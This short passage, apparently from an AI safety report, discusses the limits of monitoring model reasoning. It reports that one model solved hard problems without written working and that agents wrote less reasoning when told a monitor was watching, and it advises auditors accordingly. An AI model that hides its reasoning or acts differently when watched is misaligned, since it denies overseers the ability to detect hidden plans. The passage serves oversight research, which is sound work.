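Reading a model's reasoning would help, but the model may not write down the important part. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The equivalent figure for the best model AISI had tested before was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. An auditor who samples from deployment should therefore avoid telling the model about the sampling, and shouldn't treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as proof that the model had no hidden plan.
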